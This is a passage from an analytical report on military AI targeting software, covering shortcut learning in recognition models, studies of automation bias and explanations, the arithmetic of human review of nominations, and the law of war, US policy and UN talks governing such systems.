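A change of viewpoint can have a similar effect. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and tested networks at radar angles they had not been trained on. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another test, the training data included images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, while the nearest images of the other ten types were 45 degrees away. The network recognised those ten types only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at the test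 angle. It labelled about 90% of their images as one of the 30 types, apparently because it had learned to treat the viewing angle as a clue to the type. An operator would see the name of a familiar vehicle and have no sign that the training data lacked images of the real one at that angle.

A poor result in a new place doesn't identify the cause, because terrain, sensor and vehicles may all have changed. A good result can also mislead, for example if the model relies on grass and the new test range has the same kind. Chapagai and colleagues found that their networks ranked findings better in Hanoi than at the original hospital, which may reflect more careful labels in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network still ranked cases of fluid in the lungs fairly well, but the share of those cases it reported at the original threshold fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Testers therefore need to check the threshold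 separately from the ranking.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An accurate explanation is useful only if people understand it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions. Each person saw a wavy line with the influential stretch highlighted. The correct class depended on whether that stretch contained an added peak or valley. With fully correct highlighting, participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern. When 30% of the highlighted area was wrong, accuracy fell to 54%.

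*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the strongest evidence in favour of heat maps. Factory workers checking electronic products overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions when they had heat maps and 86.4% when they had only its score. But radiologists overruled 50.8% with heat maps and 57.7% without. The difference may be because the factory workers could compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product. An analyst looking at a blurred vehicle will often have no such picture.

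*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with clinicians and finds a similar gap between how much people like explanations and how much explanations help. Only six of the studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both benefits came from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives, such as arguments for and against a diagnosis, but those studies had only 10 and 16 participants. In a larger study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

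Written explanations have had mixed results too. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, found that explanations improved performance among 4,302 people classifying radiology reports. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more a language model's explanation convinced people, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. A language model's fluent justification for ranking a target highly could have the same effect.

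Explanations that people can check against the original evidence look more promising. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, readers of chest X-rays looked back and forth between the AI's output and the image more often when the AI's advice was wrong, and checkable explanations strengthened this tendency. None of these experiments involved choosing targets, where an opponent may be trying to deceive the system.

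### Explainable models or measured reliability

Some researchers argue that lethal uses require explainable models. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) calls explainability crucial for trust and accountability in autonomous weapons. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that engineers struggle to diagnose failures they can't explain, and that nobody can test a neural network under all conditions. The MSTAR case supports this view, because the 99% scores were correct but didn't show that the networks relied on the background.

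Others put measured performance first. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls on AI researchers to help define performance thresholds and stress-test deployed weapons. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that full explainability may be unattainable and recommends assessing the risk of an opaque model and doing far more scenario-based testing. According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), making a model more explainable often reduces its performance. If an interpretable model wrongly flagged 2% of civilians and an opaque one 1%, requiring the interpretable model would double the number of civilians wrongly flagged.

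The evidence favours making measured reliability the condition for use, provided that the tests include images with masked backgrounds and images from new places. Interpretable models can learn shortcuts too, as *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* warns, although people may be able to find and remove the faulty concept. Knowing which features a model relies on still helps testers choose the next test. If masking shows that a model relies on grass, for example, they should test it in a town.

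The case for judging a model by its measured reliability is weaker when good tests don't exist. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an American study that judged conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Freezing the weights removes part of that difficulty, but testers still lack the confirmed non-members they need to check a score that ranks people. If measured reliability is the standard, the score cannot justify an attack, however plausible its explanation.

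A list of influential features explains how the software produced a score, but a commander deciding on an individual strike needs evidence about the person. Having changed phones twice may correctly explain someone's high score without being evidence that he is a fighter. Video of him firing a rocket would be evidence, and an analyst can check it without understanding the network.

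## Judging the human check on a nomination

Human approval protects against a system's errors only if the reviewer can tell wrong nominations from right ones and refuses the wrong ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An overseer can check whether approval is a real safeguard by asking whether reviewers have enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the system, knowledge of the system's error rates, and the power to refuse.

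### What a reviewer needs

The time spent on each review is the easiest of these to verify if software logs when reviewers open and close each file. A reviewer could not read much in the 20 seconds reported for Lavender's junior suspects.

Evidence is independent if it would probably look different had the machine been wrong. If a system nominates a man because his phone was often near a militant's, video of what the man himself was doing would be independent evidence. A map of the two phones' movements would not, because it shows the same location records. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision support software may analyse the intelligence, recommend the targets and rank the commander's options. A reviewer who sees only what the software displays cannot tell what it left out.

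Reviewers also need to know the error rate at the threshold in use that day and for the kind of nomination they are reviewing, since the rate for some groups, such as police officers, can be much higher than the average.

Reviewers have the power to refuse if a refusal stops the strike and does not count against them. Records can show whether they use this power. If a later audit finds that 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, but reviewers refused only ten of the 1,000, they caught at most a tenth of the errors.

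A high refusal rate does not prove that the check works either. A reviewer who refuses 200 of those 1,000 nominations at random removes about 20 wrong ones and 180 right ones. About 80 of the 800 approved are then wrong, which is still 10%. A reviewer who refuses only 80, of which 70 are wrong, leaves 30 errors among 920 approvals, or about 3%. Many experiments measure how much people trust a machine, which alone does not show whether they catch its mistakes.

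### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can make a reviewer act on wrong advice from software, or overlook something because the software gave no alert. Researchers have tested for the first error with tasks that resemble military ones.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

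People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their knowledge and experience of AI made a modest difference. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as distrust among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot. But these figures include every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or caused one, so those with the most background may also have ignored more good advice.

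The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who identify aircraft little better than chance have good reason to accept help, so the results may not apply to trained analysts.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

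| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since people still reversed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine displayed its disagreement as text. When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and therefore contained no information. A reviewer who becomes more confident because the software agrees may be making the same mistake.

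Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The participants were university students in the first experiment and people recruited online in the second. They could check the robot's answer only against their brief memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. The experiments are therefore most relevant to reviewers who have no independent evidence.

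Advice can also change decisions when it contains no new facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 48% of the cadets changed their answer. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 93% of those who had changed their answer changed it again. The robot and the human had nearly the same influence, but the two groups had only 41 and 21 cadets, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser, which replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove.

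### Are soldiers better at resisting it?

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against a picture guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, while the survey group did so in 9.0%.

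Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

These rates are much lower than the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, but the two studies seem to count different cases. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, whereas Kahn and colleagues seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a participant's wrong answer, leaving no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, 77% of the cadets' answers and 52% of the public's were right. If their first answers in the main task were right equally often, then among participants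 who started with the right answer, about 11% of cadets and 35% of the public gave it up. On that estimate, the cadets' advantage is larger than in the published rates.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. It is good for a reviewer to pay attention to test results, but here the description did not predict accuracy, since chance determined which advice was right. A reviewer told only that a system is "well tested" could be misled in the same way and needs the actual error rates.

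Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but their study did not test this. Participants' background in AI had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the other differences. The cadets were student volunteers who received a small course credit, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The task had time limits, but nobody was tired, in danger or under pressure from a superior to find more targets. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert.

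Serving personnel, however, were reluctant to rely on the machine in two experiments described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The 2,015 Israeli military participants used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the paper's abstract, carried in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed this reluctance, called algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study.

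This is the best available evidence against the common assumption that soldiers simply defer to software. But it only compares trust in two sources. Someone could approve fewer of the machine's nominations and still approve most of the wrong ones, as the reviewer who refused 200 at random did. Closing the gap in trust is likewise an improvement only if the additional approvals were justified.

Participants in a study also consider a few scenarios carefully, whereas a reviewer may be on the two-hundredth nomination of a shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A force could therefore distrust a new system at first, then trust it too much after months of mostly correct nominations.

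### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers who distrust a machine can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

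Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators' established practice was to rely on the automated settings. A general instruction to distrust the machine might have helped in the Patriot accidents but would have been useless or harmful on the Vincennes. Reviewers again need independent evidence to tell which of these situations they are in.

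It is unclear how common algorithm aversion is among cadets. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. But if half the advice was right, those figures would mean people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count appears to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it. The similar percentages therefore do not show that cadets were as likely as the public to reject good advice.

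A reviewer's two possible errors have different consequences. Approving a wrong nomination may kill a civilian. Refusing a correct one usually lets a fighter escape, but it can also let a rocket team fire. If a machine indicates that a target is civilian, as on the Vincennes, rejecting that advice may be the deadlier mistake. A test of reviewers should report both error rates and include cases in which the machine warns against an attack.

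### Minutes per nomination

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and that AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true if AI saves time in finding and sorting information. But if faster analysis also produces more nominations for the same reviewers, each nomination gets less human attention.

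Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. For the table, suppose also that 10% of nominations are wrong, the error rate reported for Lavender, and that the reviewers never reject a correct one.

| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
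| 5,000 | 2.9 | 50% | 250 | 5.3% |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 20% | 400 | 8.2% |

Even in the first row, where reviewers have almost a quarter of an hour and catch half the errors, about one approval in 19 is wrong. The second row assumes that they catch the same share of errors in a fifth of the time. If they caught only 20%, five times as many nominations would lead to eight times as many wrong approvals. The 20% is only an illustration, because no public study appears to have measured how much military reviewers' performance falls when they have less time.

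The general formula, with *w* for the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* for the share of those that reviewers catch and *r* for the share of correct nominations they refuse, is:

wrong share of approvals = *w* × (1 − *c*) / (*w* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *r*))

If the reviewers in the first row also refused 10% of the correct nominations, the share of approvals that were wrong would rise from 5.3% (50 of 950) to 5.8% (50 of 860).

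The times in the table are upper limits, because reviewers also need meals, breaks and handovers, and may have to wait for new video. The force would need 100 reviewers to give each of 5,000 nominations the full 14.4 minutes. The Cove, an Australian Army website, discusses decision loops of under 90 seconds. At 90 seconds each, the same 20 reviewers could go through 9,600 nominations a day.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, so the number in the first row is realistic. Because planners may have chosen many of those targets in advance, an investigator should add up all the time people spent checking a target, including before the war, and record how old the evidence was when they last looked at it.

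### Remedies for a weak check

Four remedies are to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice, to plant test cases, to add a second reviewer and to cap the number of nominations. No public study appears to have tested any of them on people reviewing real nominations, so the case for each depends on arithmetic and on experiments with other tasks.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people deliberate before they see the machine's advice. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, however, participants answered before the robot did, and most still reversed their answer when it disagreed. Committing to an answer first therefore does not prevent deference. It may still reduce it, but we cannot tell from this experiment because it had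 no comparison group that saw the advice first.

Recording a reviewer's answer before they see the software's advice also lets supervisors check whether the advice improves the reviewer's decisions or merely changes them. But it is hard to hide the software's assessment when a file reaches the reviewer only because the software flagged it. Supervisors could mix in files that the software did not flag, or have reviewers say what an image shows before its label appears.

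Supervisors can test the human check directly by adding nominations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Adding 50 a day to a queue of 1,000 takes about 5% more work. If reviewers refuse 25 of the first 50, the true rate at which they catch wrong nominations could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower. After a week and 350 cases, the margin is about five points. Supervisors should also add nominations known to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

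The planted errors must resemble the system's real ones, such as a water tanker labelled as a missile launcher, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them as tests. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, though this needs testing. An approved test case could lead to a real strike, so the software must block the case before anyone can order an attack.

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the example with 1,000 nominations, if each catches half the errors independently, 25 wrong nominations remain among 925 approvals, or 2.7%. The second reviewer may catch few of the remaining errors if both look at the same misleading file, or if the second can see that the first has approved it. If the second catches only a fifth of them, 40 remain among 940 approvals, or 4.3%. It would be better to give the second reviewer a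 different source of evidence and hide the first reviewer's decision.

Requiring a second review of each nomination may not help if the force adds no reviewers. If the same 20 people have to review every nomination twice, the time for each review falls from 14.4 to 7.2 minutes. If this lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 30%, two independent reviews would catch 51% of the errors (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), almost the same as one longer review.

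A cap on the number of nominations per day gives reviewers enough time to check each one. If tests with planted cases show that a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 480 nominations a day, and a commander who wants more must find more reviewers. Raising the system's threshold is a sensible way to stay under the cap because it usually also increases precision. If 5% of the 480 nominations were wrong, and reviewers caught half of those and approved the rest, 12 of the 468 approvals would be wrong, or 2.6%.

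The main objection to a cap is that some lawful targets would escape attack, including some that threaten the force's own troops or civilians. Commanders could exempt immediate threats, but they would need to record each exemption, or exemptions could become routine. Shereshevsky gives a reason to accept that some lawful targets will escape. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often left such targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He argues that the increase could cause far more destruction even if every target were lawful. He presents this as theory and says it is an open question whether forces without such software would destroy less.

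A cap gives reviewers time but no new evidence, so they may spend 30 minutes only rereading the machine's file. Supervisors should keep planting test cases after introducing a cap. If reviewers do not catch a larger share of them, supervisors should lower the cap or supply better evidence.

Some errors are visible only across many nominations. A reviewer who refuses a nomination because a water tanker was mislabelled may not know that other reviewers refused 30 more for the same reason that week. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units appoint an officer to record system flaws and user mistakes. That record will help only if reviewers give a reason for each refusal, and the form should be short enough that refusing takes no more effort than approving.

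## Deciding whether a system may be used: law, policy and approval

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, determines what a reviewer's evidence must establish. A legal adviser applies this law when a force considers acquiring a system, to decide whether the force may use it at all, and again before an attack, to decide whether the force may act on a particular nomination.

### The rules for a single nomination

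Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it. Both accept that customary law requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm, but they dispute some of the details.

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A legal adviser should therefore start with the class of people that the developers trained the model to find. "Affiliated with Hamas", reportedly the standard for checking Lavender, is not a legal category. A police officer or clerk who works for a government run by an armed group is normally a civilian,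 and civil defence workers have special protection. If the training labels count such people as members of the group, even a model that reproduces the labels perfectly will nominate protected civilians as targets.

Article 50 deals with uncertainty. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat that person as one.

Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Verification includes checking the age of the evidence. Klare reports that in the Minab case, intelligence maps had not shown that a former military site was now a school.

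"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If a drone is already overhead and ten minutes of video would show who is carrying a nominated phone, that check is probably feasible. Troops under rocket fire may have no time for it. A shortage of reviewers is a weaker excuse for skipping the check when the force chose how many nominations to produce.

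The proportionality rule, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose software nominates a man as a junior fighter while his phone is in a house with four other people, and tests found that 90% of similar nominations were correct. The adviser must consider whether the man is a lawful target before assessing proportionality, and cannot simply count the 10% chance of error as part of the expected harm to civilians. If real doubt about the man remains after every feasible check, the force may not attack him, however few other people are in danger. If other evidence establishes that he is a fighter, the adviser must still consider the four other people, who are not reflected in his score, and ask whether the force could attack him later on an empty road.

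### Whether a score can establish that someone is a fighter

States disagree about how much doubt triggers Article 50's presumption of civilian status, since the article gives no percentage. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The Pentagon's lawyers previously denied, in the department's *Law of War Manual*, that customary law contained any such presumption. Under the manual's July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

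States also disagree about what an attacker has to prove. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC said that a member of an armed group is a lawful target at all times only if their continuing role is to take part in combat. On this view, recruiters and fundraisers normally remain civilians. The United States uses a broader idea of membership. A man's calls and chat groups may be fairly good evidence that he belongs to an organisation, which would largely satisfy the American test, but they are much weaker evidence that he fights.

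The case against relying on a score is that it measures only resemblance to known members and can lag behind a change in legal status. A man who has surrendered or been badly wounded keeps the same call history and so, for a time, the same score.

Defenders of such tools can reply that the law has never demanded certainty. Informers' reports also have an error rate, and usually nobody has measured it. If a commander may rely on a human source who is right nine times in ten, it seems odd to reject software that is right equally often. But armed forces do not usually claim that a score is enough, and the Israeli procedures described earlier forbid relying on one alone. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court also held that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities,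 and that the army bears a heavy burden of proof.

The objection is persuasive when the score stands alone, but it does not rule out using a score as one piece of evidence. How much doubt remains depends on what else the reviewer knows. If 90% of nominations are correct, the odds that a nominated man is a fighter are 9 to 1. Suppose video then shows him doing something that is nine times as common among correctly nominated people as among wrongly nominated ones:

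odds = 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a probability of about 98.8%

A map drawn from the same phone records would leave the odds at 9 to 1, because it adds no new information. If the reviewer learned that the man was a police officer, the odds would fall to 3 to 7, because only 30% of flagged police and civil defence workers in the earlier example were members. The same video would then raise the probability to only about 79%. None of these percentages is a legal threshold, but the calculation helps an adviser see which further evidence would reduce the doubt.

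The law generally judges an attack by what the attacker knew or should have known at the time. Suppose testers have told a commander that one nomination in ten is wrong. If the commander approved 1,000 such nominations without further checks, he or she could expect about 100 attacks on people who were not fighters, and could hardly call each one an unforeseeable mistake.

### Weapons review, and software that may not count as a weapon

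Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews weapons under its own policy.

It is unsettled whether software that nominates people as targets needs the legal review given to new weapons and methods of warfare. It could be seen as an intelligence tool, like a map or a database, or a force that finds its targets by scoring a whole population could be seen as using a new method of warfare. The second, broader view fits the purpose of the review better, because a flaw in the model can affect whom the force attacks. A state that takes the narrower view can still review the software voluntarily. A review of software goes out of date faster than a review of a missile, since retraining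 can change whom the model nominates without any visible change to the software.

Wood and colleagues argue against regulating "AI" as such, because objections to one type of system often don't apply to another. They separately discuss software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and autonomous weapons. These distinctions matter because most existing rules written specifically for military autonomy cover only weapons.

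The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such systems need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and help set priorities. It must meet the directive's design and testing requirements but generally does not need this senior approval. The directive applies only to weapon systems.

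The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level may differ between weapons. It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way.

The table applies the directive, and the UN expert group's draft definition of December 2025, to three uses of the same recognition model.

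| Use of the model | UN draft definition | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| A drone finds, chooses and attacks a vehicle by itself | Covered | Autonomous weapon, normally with senior review |
| A missile launcher highlights vehicles and its operator selects one | Not covered | Semi-autonomous weapon, with design and testing rules |
| A map platform ranks people for an officer to approve | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the platform counts as part of a weapon system |

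The boundary between the last two rows is not always clear. Maven can send fire missions directly to the Army's artillery software, so one could argue that the platform and the guns together form a weapon system. Legislators should ask the Pentagon how it has classified each configuration, and why. The duties of distinction, precaution and proportionality apply to the attack however the software used to prepare it is classified.

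An adviser should also confirm which version of the directive is in force. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe the Biden administration's rules on AI risk as inadequate and warn that President Trump may weaken them further.

### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons rather than forbidding particular uses. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The following year's act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

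The act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, added a duty to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. It also ordered the Pentagon to create a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. That framework could cover software that ranks people, depending on how the Pentagon writes it, whereas the reports on autonomous weapons probably leave such software out. Congress usually finishes its annual authorisation act in December, so advisers need to check whether the act for fiscal year 2027 has changed any of these duties.

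Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Her bill would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and to launch nuclear weapons. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Members could still reintroduce it or add its provisions to another act. Even if enacted, the limit on autonomous killing would have little effect on a system like Lavender, because a person approves the targets it nominates.

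### The UN talks

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to another, Turkey's delegate said at the group's closing session that the talks had reached "the threshold of consensus" and called the agreed elements a solid basis for future work.

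The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to decide in November what to do with those elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate".

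The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate that commits the parties to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but creates no new legal duties for now. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately, as 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before.

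Decision-support software would probably fall outside that instrument under the draft definition, because it does not attack anything itself. In 2025, delegations argued over whether to include the word "identify" in the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The chair's text at the time described a weapon that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention. In its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS had changed this to "identify, select, and engage". The extra word may narrow the definition, because a state could argue that a weapon falls outside it if a person does the identifying.

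The draft also left out previously agreed language that would matter to testers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants wanted to restore this language, which covered predictability, traceability and reliability.

The ICRC's own campaign also concentrates on weapons. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) calls for rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, used broader language at the Security Council on 24 November, arguing that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). "Technology" could include decision-support systems, but her speech does not create an obligation.

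### Human oversight in the buying rules

Without a treaty or statute that clearly covers these systems, a government's best chance to demand evidence is before it buys one. The Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules designed to deliver new versions quickly. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested these rules on an imaginary programme that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They followed it through the planning phase alongside an ordinary flight-planning program and rated how well the rules and related guidance covered five concerns.

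| Concern | Coverage | Main gap for the targeting programme |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific guidance is in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Maintenance | Partial | No standard trigger for retraining or renewed approval |
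| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review gate in the core rules |

The rating for human oversight is "partial" rather than "absent" because the Pentagon has ethical principles and a strategy for responsible AI. But the core instruction gives officials no fixed way to verify, before the programme leaves planning, that a person will be able to supervise, override or switch off the system. A programme office might still write a good oversight plan, but only if its staff know to do so.

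If nobody has recorded which data and weights went into a release, people investigating a bad strike may be unable to tell whether the error came from poisoned data, a compromised model or a software fault. Lugo and Davis also warn that officials may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

The rules were generally adequate for the flight-planning program, which suggests that the gaps are related to AI and not just to flexible rules. But one analyst made all the ratings, and the researchers did not examine a real programme, so they could not observe what individual offices add. Their favourable assessment of monitoring after purchase relies on a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, that excludes national security systems. A real targeting programme would probably be such a system, so the rules may cover it less well than the ratings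 suggest.

### Cuts to the offices that check

Of the five concerns, testing has the best written guidance, but the Pentagon has reduced the independent staff who oversee it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing of major weapons under realistic conditions. Its workforce was to fall from 94 to 45 (30 civilians and 15 service members), according to Defense One's *The D Brief* (2025). Hegseth said the changes would save $300 million a year but gave no details.

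The order also ended the office's contractor support, as the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, received notice that all its tasks for the office were over, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office said the nominee to lead the testing office would not commit to reviewing the weapons and programmes Congress had flagged, in a statement cited in the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

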